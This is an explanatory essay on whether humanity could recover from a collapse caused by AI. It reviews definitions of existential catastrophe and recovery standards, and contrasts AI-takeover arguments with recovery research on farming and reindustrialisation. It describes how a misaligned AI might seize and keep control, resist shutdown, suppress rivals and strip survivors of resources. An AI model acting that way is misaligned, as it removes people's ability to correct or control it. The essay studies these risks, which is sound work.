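# Whether humanity could recover from a civilisational collapse caused by AI

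## What collapse, recovery and existential catastrophe mean

A civilisational collapse is a worldwide loss of most industry, government and trade that falls short of human extinction. It would usually involve the death of a large share of the population. There have been many regional collapses, such as the fall of the Western Roman Empire, but no global one. Most writing on the subject is about collapse caused by nuclear war, pandemics or extreme climate change, and artificial intelligence is a newer candidate. A misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend, might attack people or seize the resources they live on. People might also use an obedient AI to build weapons, or come to depend on AI systems that then fail.

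Many of these disasters would leave survivors, and researchers disagree about what would happen to them. Some expect the damage to be permanent, mainly because the AI might still be there. Others expect the survivors' descendants to rebuild over centuries, as they might after a plague. A third group agrees that they would rebuild but thinks the new civilisation would have a worse chance of a good future than the present one. Much of this disagreement is about facts, but some of it arises because writers use "recovery" for anything from reliable harvests to the settlement of other stars.

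### When a catastrophe is existential

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term "existential risk" into this field. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) classifies risks by scope, which can be personal, local or global, and by intensity, which can be endurable or terminal. People can recover from endurable harm or find ways to live with it. Terminal harm kills or permanently cripples its victims. Existential risks are both global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years both fall outside the definition, because humanity could eventually recover from either.

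Because the definition of existential catastrophe includes the loss of humanity's potential, it covers some disasters that people survive. Bostrom called one class of these "crunches", in which human life goes on but humanity never develops into something much more capable. One example is a modern civilisation that falls to a primitive level and never regains current technology. Bostrom thought crunches much less likely than sudden extinction, but said a marked slowdown in technological progress would be a reason to look at them again.

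In a 2013 paper in the journal *Global Policy*, Bostrom reworded the definition to cover premature extinction and the "permanent and drastic destruction" of the potential for desirable development. He also distinguished two kinds of collapse. In an "unrecovered collapse", humanity loses much of its economic and technological capability and never regains it. In a "recurrent collapse", humanity regains what it lost but collapses again, and never breaks out of the cycle. Recurrent collapse is an existential catastrophe even though humanity rebuilds each time, because humanity never reaches technological maturity, the stage at which it has nearly all feasible capabilities.

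Most later writers quote the definition in the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), which describes an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which depends on the futures still open to it. *The Precipice* distinguishes three forms: extinction, an unrecoverable collapse that leaves "a world without civilization", and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation continues in a terrible and unchangeable state. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord gave an example of unrecoverable collapse in which a catastrophe brings down civilisation and ruins the environment so badly that people remain foragers forever. He excluded new dark ages that humanity could eventually leave behind, terrible as they would be.

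On both philosophers' definitions, the death toll alone does not determine whether a collapse is existential. A disaster that killed half of humanity and left the rest foraging forever would be an existential catastrophe, but one that killed nine-tenths would not be if, five centuries later, civilisation were as rich, capable and safe as any that might have existed without it.

Defining an existential catastrophe as a permanent loss creates a problem, because nobody living after a collapse could be sure that the loss was permanent. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) illustrates this with an imaginary totalitarian regime that rules the whole Earth and leaves humanity only a slight chance of escape. It seems right to call the start of such a regime an existential catastrophe, since people have the same reasons to prevent it as any other. But if humanity does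 escape, the loss was not permanent. Ord's book deals with this partly by widening the definition. His wording, as quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, includes collapses that leave "some remote chance of recovery", provided that very little of humanity's potential remains. Convergence Analysis would prefer the definition itself to refer to the loss of "the vast majority" of potential.

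Cotton-Barratt and Ord instead proposed defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Expected value is the value of each possible future multiplied by its probability, added up over all of them. Under this definition, we can classify an event without knowing how history ends. The regime's takeover is an existential catastrophe on the day it happens. If the last hope of escape later disappears, that loss is a second existential catastrophe. If people do escape, the gain offsets the earlier loss. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, prefers a version in which the loss of expected value must also be permanent. Greaves also suggests, without claiming to prove it, that definitions based on potential and on expected value are equivalent under the best interpretation of "potential".

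A collapse can qualify as an existential catastrophe if survivors never rebuild. Under the expected-value approach, it can also qualify if they rebuild everything they had but still face a much lower chance of a good future than their ancestors did.

*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that definitions of this kind set the bar so high that genocides, mass enslavement and world wars fall below it, which comes close to rationalising the suffering of the peoples who endured them. Bostrom had written that a risk can be endurable without being acceptable. The objection is still strong against his remark that history's worst disasters were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". It is weaker against the distinction between endurable and existential risks, because anyone who asks whether the survivors' descendants could rebuild needs a word for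 the case in which they could not.

### Standards of recovery

Whether a collapse is permanent depends on what has to come back. A user called Arepo on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who study these risks, complains that writers rarely define recovery and have no standard definition. Arepo proposes that a civilisation has recovered when it regains technology up to, but not beyond, the level at which it could cause its own collapse.

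Other writers use lower or higher standards for recovery. The simplest is that population returns to its earlier level. *Irrecoverable collapse*, another essay on the same forum, calls a collapse irrecoverable only if population never returns to its earlier level and neither do science, technology and industry. A small but advanced society would therefore not count as an irrecoverable collapse. The essay casts doubt on the idea that populations rebound by themselves, citing Michael Geruso and Dean Spears, who argue that human populations do not automatically grow and that technological progress depends on population size.

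Agriculture is a more modest standard. Survivors meet it when they can feed themselves by farming, without relying on old stores or wild food, and Ord's permanent foragers never do. The next standard is industry. By the rough test in Arepo's earlier post *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe*, survivors reach it when the energy each person captures rises over a century by more than five times as much as it did in any of the previous five centuries. According to Arepo, the philosopher William MacAskill stops at about this point in *What We Owe the Future*, which has a full chapter on recovery from collapse.

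Bostrom's crunch implies a stricter standard for recovery: a return to today's technology, including advanced computer chips and so the means to build AI again. Arepo's slightly less strict definition requires a return to the time of perils, the period in which a civilisation can destroy itself and has not yet become safe from doing so. Humanity entered that period with nuclear weapons in 1945, long before it had modern chips, so a rebuilt society could become dangerous to itself decades before it regained today's technology.

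The most demanding standard of recovery is a lasting, flourishing future. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* defines this as self-sustaining colonies in at least two star systems, on the reasoning that no single disaster would then be likely to end everything. The important part of the standard is lasting safety, since a person could care about the long future without caring about other stars. On this view, a return to industry, or even to present-day technology, is only a stage in recovery. Arepo argues that researchers should estimate the chance of reaching such a future, allowing for several collapses along the way, and has built a numerical model to do so.

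### What an AI-caused collapse leaves behind

Unlike an asteroid, an AI that causes a collapse may still be active afterwards and may be pursuing plans. For the survivors, this matters more than how the collapse began. An engineered disease leaves much the same world behind whether an AI or a terrorist released it, but that world is very different if a hostile AI is still at work. AI-caused collapses are therefore best classified by what remains afterwards.

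AI may remain in control after a collapse. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain lasting control over the world against the will of the people in it. For example, a misaligned AI might seize a world in which robots already run the mines, power stations and factories, kill most people, and carry on without them. To keep control with few or no human workers, the AI would have to be self-sufficient, a term from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra for AI systems with enough machines, power and factories to maintain and multiply themselves without human labour. Survivors might have the skills to rebuild but not the freedom to do it, which would be closer to Ord's dystopia than to his world without civilisation.

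Whether an AI takeover would be an existential catastrophe also depends on whose future counts. Greaves takes "humanity" to mean all intelligent, sentient life that originates on Earth. Under this definition, even a takeover that killed every human would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe, if the AI went on to create great numbers of beings with good lives. It plainly would be one under a narrower definition that counts only what happens to human beings.

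Another possibility is that AI survives but is damaged or still depends on people. For example, a misaligned AI might try to take over too early, wreck the world economy, and end up confined to a few sites that need human technicians. This situation is unstable because the AI may still take control if it repairs its supply lines, and it will stop running if the technicians die or leave.

AI may also stop working when the infrastructure fails. For example, two governments might use AI to direct a war that destroys the power grids, shutting down every data centre. The survivors' position would then be closest to the one after a nuclear war or pandemic that didn't involve AI.

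Finally, collapse could result from accumulated damage with no single cause. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, describes how AI could contribute to cyberattacks, disinformation, unemployment, accidents in critical systems and the spread of weapons. Each of these would leave society less able to deal with the others, so together they would do more harm than they would separately. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, whose work Bales treats as complementary, calls this kind of risk accumulative. For example, years of AI-driven unemployment and disinformation could weaken governments until a pandemic they could once have contained brings them down. Bales argues only that such a course is plausible enough to deserve study, and mentions greater exposure to pandemics and nuclear war as one of several ways it might end. Some AI systems would probably still be running afterwards, used by whichever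 states and companies remained.

### A worked example

Suppose a small group uses an AI system to design and spread a disease that kills 90% of the world's roughly eight billion people. The 800 million survivors are about as many people as lived in the mid-eighteenth century. Too few engineers are left to run the power grid, so it fails, and the data centres fail with it. People caused this collapse using AI as a tool, and no working AI remains.

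Suppose also that the survivors are harvesting crops regularly within a few years and that their population then grows by 1% a year. The other dates in the table are invented only to show how the verdict changes.

| Standard | What the survivors must have | When they meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | Enough farming to feed themselves | Within a few years |
| Industry | Factories and machine power in wide use | Year 150 |
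| Population | About eight billion people | About year 230 |
| Return to the time of perils | Technology that could bring down their own civilisation | Year 250 |
| Today's technology | Everything made now, including advanced chips | Year 400 |
| A lasting, flourishing future | A civilisation safe from its own destruction | Uncertain |

Historians could disagree about whether this society in year 200 has recovered or is still a collapsed civilisation. It has farms and factories, but under six billion people and nothing like a modern computer. The date when it meets the population standard also depends heavily on the growth rate. At 0.5% a year the wait doubles to about 460 years, and with no growth the survivors never meet the standard.

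Leftover weapons make it harder to date the time of perils, because survivors who inherit working missiles could do enormous damage long before they can build their own. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* keeps its model simple by treating the use of such weapons as part of the original catastrophe.

If progress stops in year 300 and nobody ever makes advanced chips again, this society has still recovered under Arepo's definition, because it has regained the ability to destroy itself. Under Bostrom's 2002 test, however, it is in a crunch, and the attack was an existential catastrophe.

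The final row has no date because the verdict turns on a probability. Let *p* be the chance of a lasting good future just before the attack, and *q* the chance just after it. If such a future would be worth the same whenever it came, and every other outcome is worth little beside it, then

share of expected value lost = 1 − *q*/*p*

If *p* was 50% and *q* is 40%, the attack reduced humanity's expected value by a fifth. It would be the deadliest event in history, but hardly an existential catastrophe. If *q* is instead 5%, the attack reduced expected value by nine-tenths and was an existential catastrophe, even if the survivors meet every other standard on the dates in the table. The record of the rebuilding would look the same in both cases.

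A judgement about an AI-caused collapse based on real numbers rather than invented ones would depend on four questions. Would enough people survive in the right places to keep farming and grow in number? Would the AI outlast the society that maintained it? Could the survivors' descendants regain computer chips and the technical knowledge behind them? Would a rebuilt society develop advanced AI again and face the same danger?

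## The view that an AI-caused collapse would be permanent

Some AI safety researchers argue that a collapse caused by an AI takeover would be permanent because the AI would still be at work afterwards, however much or little it destroyed at the start. AISafety.info's *Defeat may be irreversibly catastrophic*, part of an introduction to AI risk by specialists and volunteers, describes a misaligned AI that has won as an adversary that "continues to optimize the world for its own ends". Survivors of a pandemic or a nuclear war would also live in a damaged world, but the cause of the damage would have stopped, since a disease runs out of people to infect and a war ends when the armies or the weapons are gone.

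The argument has four steps:

1. A misaligned AI wins control of the world.
2. Control helps with almost any long-term goal, so the AI has a reason to keep it.
3. The AI is capable enough to defeat every attempt to take control back.
4. Survivors cannot rebuild without land, energy and freedom of action. The AI controls all of these and has no reason to give them up.

The first step is an assumption. The second relies on two ideas that Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, traces to Bostrom. One is that an AI of any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. The other, instrumental convergence, is that very different final goals call for the same means, such as staying switched on and gathering resources. In Bostrom's example, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips would resist shutdown, because shutdown means fewer paperclips, and would keep acquiring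 metal and energy for as long as any remained, even if it had no hostility towards people. *Why would misaligned AI pose a threat that we can't deal with?*, another AISafety.info article, adds that a powerful misaligned AI would try to make the effects of its actions permanent by preventing people from interfering.

The third step needs some defence, because many human rulers have tried to keep power for ever and none has managed it. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) list what has made past regimes unstable, including foreign intervention, ageing and death, and social or technological changes that favoured new values. Few of these would threaten an AI that ruled the whole world. It would have no foreign enemies and would not grow old, and it could decide which technologies anyone else developed. *Why an AI takeover could be very likely*, by PauseAI, a group that campaigns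 to halt AI development, makes "A successful takeover is permanent" a separate step in its argument. Separating this step makes sense because an AI might be able to win control but not keep it.

Many people who argue this way expect no survivors. The research leaders of MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. Nate Soares (2023), in the discussion beneath his essay *But why would the AI kill us?*, thinks it unlikely that people would live on "shackled forever to a low tech level". But if some people did survive, the four steps imply that they and their descendants would never regain what they had lost.

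### Three ways to block recovery

An AI could stop survivors from building a rival. People who have built one superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, might build another. Soares argues that the second could threaten the first even if people alone could not. He thinks killing everyone would be easier for the AI than protecting all its infrastructure from whatever people built next.

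Not all survivors would pose this threat, since a fishing village could not train AI. AISafety.info's *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* reports forecasters' argument that an AI might ignore remote populations, at least until they started to rebuild civilisation. Survivors might then farm and grow in number for centuries while the AI destroyed any workshop that began to make electronics. They would meet the agricultural standard of recovery and perhaps the population standard, but never return to today's technology, which puts them in one of Bostrom's crunches. The AI could enforce this limit without mass killing. A commenter on Soares's essay estimates that several superintelligent AI police for every human would take few resources compared with keeping the humans alive.

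An AI could also take the land, energy and materials that survivors need. AISafety.info describes a victorious AI as "a technological civilization in its own right", with industry that could double much faster than any human economy. It might cover the Earth's surface with factories and data centres, heat the planet with their waste energy, or surround the Sun with machinery that captures its light. Any of these, carried far enough, would kill everyone. A less extreme expansion could leave survivors but prevent recovery, for example if the AI took the best farmland for solar panels and dug up the ores that people would need to rebuild industry. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in a reply to Soares's essay, considers climate damage from rapid industrial growth a more plausible danger than the capture of the Sun's light.

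An AI could also keep people alive but leave them unable to live without it. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers an AI with only a slight motive to preserve people. It might boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere, yet keep some people in a shelter. They could not leave and start farming, because nothing outside would grow. People can also become dependent gradually. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that people and firms have less reason to invest in a skill once they expect machines to take it over. If machines ran the farms, hospitals and power stations for two or three generations, hardly anyone would know how to run them, and the survivors could not rebuild quickly even if the AI let them.

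### Permanent loss without a takeover

Other researchers think AI could do permanent damage without any system seizing control. In the usual picture, which Kasirzadeh calls the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt event caused by a superintelligence kills everyone or ruins humanity's prospects. The alternative is the accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society over years until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

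Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By then, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into American and Chinese blocs. Fake videos and targeted propaganda have made it hard for people to agree on basic facts. Then an AI-driven cyberattack brings down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and governments, no longer believed by their citizens, fail to restore order or help one another. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

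Kasirzadeh argues that the loss would be permanent because society would lose its capacity to correct itself. Each failure would worsen the others, and the institutions that would normally contain them would already be too weak. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past collapses of civilisations have not led to extinction or proved unrecoverable, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than any of those civilisations were. The COVID-19 pandemic, for instance, began in one region and quickly disrupted economies everywhere.

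This reply explains why a collapse might reach every country and leave no intact region to help the others, but not why it would last for centuries. The blackouts would shut down many of the AI systems too, and nothing in the scenario would stop people from building new power stations two hundred years later. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a failure, its spread and the loss of realistic ways to recover each need separate evidence. By their definition, a collapse is irreversible only if people permanently lose the capacity to preserve or restore a viable civilisation, which need not resemble today's. Kasirzadeh's scenario would meet that definition only if something else made the collapse permanent, such as a ruined climate or the permanent loss of technical knowledge.

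Bales reaches a similar conclusion about the danger under explicit assumptions that rule out a takeover: in the coming decades, power stays divided among many people and institutions, change is slow enough for people to keep up with, and no AI agent pursues a goal as insatiably as the paperclip maker. Even then, Bales thinks, interacting harms such as cyberattacks and unemployment could add up to an existential catastrophe. Bales wants researchers to take seriously outcomes such as an extreme concentration of power and the disempowerment of humanity by the systems it lives under. Either would give the catastrophe a reason to be permanent, which Kasirzadeh's blackout lacks, because whoever or whatever held power could keep using it to prevent change. If the harms instead ended in a pandemic or a nuclear war, the survivors would face no such opponent.

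Kulveit and colleagues give the fullest account of how people could lose power gradually and never regain it. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well mainly because they need people to function. Wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60% of the United States' economic output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI did most of this work better and more cheaply, firms and governments that kept people in charge would lose out to those that did not. People would still vote and shop, but with less and less effect. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on taxes and can more easily ignore their citizens.

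The loss becomes irreversible when the usual means of correction stop working. A strike has no force if machines can do the strikers' jobs. A government with firm control of automated weapons would not need soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd, and one with good enough surveillance could break up a revolt before it began. In the past, a regime that failed to meet its people's basic needs eventually collapsed because it depended on those people, but a fully automated state might survive such a failure. The remedies also tend to move the problem elsewhere. For example, if the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, citizens depend on the state for money even though it no longer needs their labour or taxes.

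Such a world might not look like a collapse. In the milder version, people are rich and the economy is growing, but they no longer decide what it is for. In the harsher version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many cannot afford food, and most people might die even as industry and trade expand.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, describes societies that slide towards disaster with hardly any opposition. In Jedlička's view, both papers include feedback that makes the risks worse but leave out feedback that would slow them, such as protest movements, political conflict and changes in public opinion. Jedlička expects fear of advanced AI to cause upheaval before the technology itself does, and thinks events could branch or reverse. The criticism is a little too strong, since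 Kasirzadeh allows for local recoveries along the way, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance and explain why it might fail. But it is convincing about the early stages, when governments and companies still need people and a mass movement could change their direction. It is much weaker once machines do the work and staff the security forces.

### Whether control would last

The argument from a persisting adversary has a gap between its second and third steps. An AI might have every reason to keep control and still lose it, or it might fail before it has fully taken control. AISafety.info accepts that people could survive a superintelligence if they stopped its takeover partway through. A failed takeover could still cause a collapse, but no AI would be in control to stop the survivors from rebuilding.

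A victorious AI might break down if it was not self-sufficient. It might also have to fight other AIs, which could weaken or destroy the ones in control. But Christiano thinks war between AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die out after a takeover. A single AI with no rivals could grow a little more slowly to spare people, but an AI in a close war might lose by waiting even a few days. Soares expects such wars to be short, because he thinks one AI could gain a decisive advantage fairly easily. However long the war lasted, the winner would be another AI. People would regain control only if the AIs destroyed so much of one another's machinery that none could keep operating.

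An AI's goals might also change over time. Finnveden and colleagues divide lasting control into preserving information, executing intentions and preventing disruption. Preserving information would be easy if an AI kept its goals in a separate file, since it could store many copies and correct errors. It would be harder if the goals were mixed up with the AI's other knowledge and shifted as it learned. But a change would help survivors only if the new goals left room for human freedom. By the reasoning of the second step, most new goals would give the AI just as much reason to stay in control.

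Under Cotton-Barratt and Ord's expected-value definition, a collapse is existential if it leaves people only a slight chance of escaping the AI's control. Defenders of the argument therefore need to show only that escape is very unlikely, which is a weaker claim than PauseAI's.

### Whether an AI would leave people alone

The fourth step assumes that the AI has no reason to let survivors have what they need. Christiano disputes this because sparing people would take so little of the AI's resources. He guesses that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, mostly by letting it expand about a month sooner. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting species they hardly think about. An AI with even a tiny preference for human survival might likewise give up that small gain to spare people.

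Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, replies that an AI would need a reason to make even a small sacrifice. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), he calculates that Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. If an AI captured the rest and left Earth its light, it would give up about the same share as the billionaire Bernard Arnault would by giving away $77 of a $170 billion fortune. Arnault does not give $77 to everyone who wants it. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks an AI would spare Earth's light just because the sacrifice was small, but it does not answer Christiano, who thinks an AI might well end up caring slightly about the civilisation that made it. Soares thinks that getting an AI to care even slightly, in a way that lasts, is nearly as hard as aligning it completely.

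In its notes, Redwood Research estimates an 85% or so chance that an AI in control would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and about a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough, for instance because several AIs were racing to expand. After also allowing for deaths during the takeover and for AIs that actively want people dead, it puts the chance of extinction after a takeover at 25% and expects about half of all people to die. A reader who accepted much of the reasoning put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10–15%. These are guesses, and they differ mostly because of different views about what training does to an AI's goals.

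An AI might also spare people because they were useful. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that mutually useful arrangements can hold even when one side is vastly more powerful, as with humans and bees. It also cites gelada monkeys, which let Ethiopian wolves roam near their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away and the monkeys help the wolves find rodents. Soares gives the counterexample of horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the car was invented. He expects a capable enough AI to build something more useful than a human trading partner. Survivors of a collapse would be in an even weaker position than people today, with few goods or skills to offer.

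Even if these reasons persuaded an AI to spare people, humanity might still not recover. Redwood Research expects people to remain disempowered after a takeover whether or not most of them survive. An AI that cared slightly about human lives could feed everyone and still forbid them to make advanced chips.

A more generous AI might let people have wealth and modern technology under close supervision. They could then rebuild their population, their industry and nearly all of today's technology without regaining control of their future. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's *AI Survival Stories* would not count this as a failure to survive. The paper counts a loss of autonomy, in which people can no longer make meaningful choices, as existential, but not a loss of control, in which AI holds political power but leaves people a good deal of freedom in their own lives. On Ord's definition, whether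 the outcome was existential would depend on how much of humanity's long-term potential the AI left open.

### Whether civilisation would have collapsed

If AISafety.info is right that a victorious AI would be a technological civilisation, factories, power stations and research would continue after a takeover, possibly on a much larger scale. Human government and trade would have collapsed, but civilisation in a broader sense would have survived. Some people would not regard that as a catastrophe. An online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, called *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, retells an argument between Elon Musk and Google co-founder Larry Page. Page looked forward to a future in which many kinds of intelligence competed for resources and the best won, and called Musk a "specieist" for taking humanity's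 side.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the survival of people now alive and the long-term future both matter, and that holding off from building superintelligence is better for both. AISafety.info argues that a misaligned AI would probably not create a good civilisation of its own, because joy and consciousness are unlikely to help with its projects, and its machines would have lives worth living only by coincidence. This is uncertain, because nobody knows whether a mind can plan and invent at a superhuman level without being conscious. If it cannot, the machines would be conscious and might have good or terrible lives. That would matter on Greaves's broad meaning of "humanity", but it would not affect whether human survivors could rebuild.

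## The view that survivors would rebuild

If a collapse leaves no hostile AI to stop survivors from rebuilding, research on recovery from nuclear wars and pandemics applies to them too. MacAskill expects the survivors' descendants to regain industry eventually, as does Luisa Rodriguez, who has studied such disasters for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute and other organisations.

MacAskill is especially confident. In an essay written after *What We Owe the Future*, he estimates that if a catastrophe killed 99.9% of people, humanity would have a well over 95% chance of eventually regaining today's technology, though he sets no deadline. About eight million people would be left, roughly twice the world's population in 10,000 BC. In the book's end notes, MacAskill warns against taking too much comfort from that comparison, since he was perfectly healthy at 20 kilograms when he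 was six but would die if his weight fell to that now.

### The historical record

Some places have recovered from disaster quickly. In *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), a podcast interview, Rodriguez describes Hiroshima, where the atomic bomb killed about a third of the people and burnt or flattened 90% of the buildings. Trains were running by about the second day, and power returned to the homes still standing within a month or so. By 1955 the city had 357,000 people, more than before the bombing. MacAskill uses the same example but adds that many of these services were very limited at first and that large parts of the city lay in ruins for years.

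The Black Death killed between 23% and 60% of Europe's population in the fourteenth century, and European wages more than doubled over the next hundred years, perhaps because each survivor had more land. Riris and colleagues (2024) traced how populations rose and fell over the last 30,000 years by pooling radiocarbon dates from 16 earlier studies, on the reasoning that larger populations leave more organic remains. Every region they studied had repeated declines. Most populations recovered within 100 to 500 years, and the longest decline lasted about 2,000. Populations that had suffered more declines tended to recover faster.

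This evidence is encouraging about population but less informative about technology, since Europeans did not forget how to farm or write during the Black Death. The rest of Japan could also send Hiroshima food, engineers and spare parts, and after a worldwide collapse there might be no such help. Rodriguez expects most disasters to leave some regions much less damaged than others, which is plausible for a disease that misses a few islands but less certain for a failure of AI systems that every country relies on.

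### Whether farming and industry would return

Rodriguez wrote a draft on this question in 2019 and 2020. It draws heavily on the work of Lewis Dartnell, whose book *The Knowledge* explains how to rebuild technology from scratch. She started from a pessimistic case in which survivors lose both industry and farming and live by hunting and gathering. Their descendants would have to repeat the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

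She thinks farming would return within years if the climate allowed it. People in several separate regions took up farming within about 5,000 years of one another, after the last glacial period ended some 11,700 years ago. The most likely explanation is that people domesticated crops once the climate became stable and mild enough to grow them.

Whether survivors would industrialise again is harder to judge because the industrial revolution happened only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. It may have needed a rare combination of cheap coal, high wages, educated inventors and a culture that rewarded them. However, ideas and goods travelled around the world by then, so other countries copied Britain before they had time to industrialise independently. Some historians think that Rome and Song dynasty China came close to industrialising. The Chinese had blast furnaces, printing and water-powered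 textile machines by the early twelfth century. But MacAskill points out that people in the Americas had farmed for thousands of years by 1500 and were still far from industrialising. Nobody knows whether they would have done so without European conquest.

Rodriguez quantified this uncertainty by modelling the wait for industry as an exponential distribution, in which industry is equally likely to begin in any given year, however long people have waited. Her hopeful version has an average wait of 10,000 years after farming begins, with a 90% chance that the wait falls between 500 and 30,000 years. Her pessimistic version assumes that Britain industrialised by luck, and that only one in ten re-runs of history would industrialise as early as ours did. This gives an average wait of about 90,000 years, with a 90% range of 4,400 to 280,000 years.

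Rodriguez's hopeful version slightly underestimates the average wait for industrialisation, given her own assumptions. She wanted it to describe a world in which half of all re-runs of history industrialise as early as ours did. If ours took 10,000 years, the average wait should be about 14,400 years. This error is small compared with the difference between her two versions.

### What survivors would start with

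Survivors would have scrap metal, tools, books and some memory of what is possible, so they would not be starting from scratch. Rodriguez estimated how much each advantage or handicap would change the speed of reindustrialisation, on a scale where 1 means the same speed as the first time.

| Factor | Change in speed |
|---|---|
| Natural resources and leftover goods | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Knowledge and skills | 1.1 to 2 times |
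| Population | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Institutions, norms and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Cultural resistance to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

Multiplying the low figures gives 2.7, which she rounds to 3, and multiplying the high ones gives 90. She divides the average waits by these numbers and estimates that industry would take 100 to 3,700 years to return on the hopeful version and 1,000 to 33,000 on the pessimistic one. Because she divided only the averages, these ranges leave out random variation in the wait itself. Even on the hopeful version, an unlucky society could take more than 10,000 years.

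Leftover goods can save a lot of time. Early toolmakers spent 200 to 300 years learning to cut a precise metal screw, but survivors who found one in an abandoned workshop could use it to make many more. During the Bosnian War, people built floating generators from car alternators and put them in rivers. In the 1980s, one machinist built a whole metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap.

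Books would help too. The world has about 2.6 million libraries, and Rodriguez estimates that 80,000 of them are in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. Paper can last for centuries in a dry climate. But having an example or a design is not always enough to reproduce a technology. Europeans lived among Roman concrete buildings for centuries without knowing how to make the material, and during the Cold War one country's spies obtained missile designs that its engineers could not reproduce. Rodriguez thinks the knowledge most important for survival and population growth is fairly easy to learn from books, but is less sure about advanced science.

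The largest figure in the table is also the least certain. Rodriguez assumes that property rights, the scientific method and other useful institutions and habits would mostly survive, and calls this part of her estimate very speculative. Without that figure, the combined effect would range from about 0.5 to 9 times. At the low end, survivors would take almost twice as long to industrialise as people did the first time.

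Her assumption about population growth may also be too optimistic. In the interview, she says that a population growing at the world's 1960s rate of about 2.2% a year would increase roughly tenfold in a century. At the slower rate she attributes to farming societies, it would take about 240 years, which implies growth of nearly 1% a year. By the figures in What We Owe The Future, population grew by an average of only 0.04% a year between 10,000 BC and 1700. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes more than 5,700 years. Survivors who understood hygiene and oral rehydration, a treatment for diarrhoea using water, sugar and salt, should do better than early farmers, but how much better depends on whether they could also grow enough food.

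The last row of the table is particularly relevant to AI, because people who blamed technology for the collapse might refuse to rebuild it. Rodriguez doubts that this would hold everyone back for long, because every group of survivors would have to keep refusing for centuries. A group that wanted to force the others to comply would need advanced weapons and surveillance. Japan's rulers kept out much foreign technology for generations, but the country modernised very quickly after American warships forced it to trade. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Rodriguez, mentions the *Dune* novels, in which people win a war against AI and ban computers but still have spaceships. Survivors with a similar ban could still have tractors, power stations and antibiotics, so they could regain industry without returning to today's level of technology.

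Long dependence on machines could leave few survivors with the skills to rebuild, but any obedient AI still running could help them. A commenter on MacAskill's essay notes that robots cannot catch a disease, and that a small number of AI systems could hold expert knowledge of nearly every field. These machines would be useful only while survivors could supply electricity and replace broken parts, which may not be very long.

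### The chance of lasting long enough

Rodriguez's final step was to ask whether humanity would die out before industry returned. She used an estimate by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), who reasoned from how long the genus *Homo* has existed that its chance of natural extinction is probably below 1 in 870,000 a year. If the risk is the same every year, then

chance of surviving *T* years = (1 − 1/870,000)^*T*

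This is 99.99% for 100 years, 99.6% for 3,700 years, and just over 96% for 33,000 years, the slowest case. Rodriguez gives the whole range as 97% to 99.99%.

The prehistoric record is a reasonable guide here because, for most of it, people were few and had simple tools, as the survivors would. But the result depends on how much of that record is included. From the history of *Homo sapiens* alone, the same researchers could conclude only that the annual risk of extinction is likely to be below 1 in 87,000. At that rate, the chance of surviving 33,000 years drops to 68%. The chance of surviving the more hopeful 3,700 years hardly changes, at about 96%.

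A more serious weakness is that the formula assumes that if people survive, they will rebuild industry. Rodriguez describes a trap in which people grow just enough food to feed themselves and dare not risk a harvest on new methods, so neither their numbers nor their knowledge increases. She thinks books and leftover tools would let survivors escape it. If she is wrong, they could live in small farming villages for 33,000 years without making any progress towards industry.

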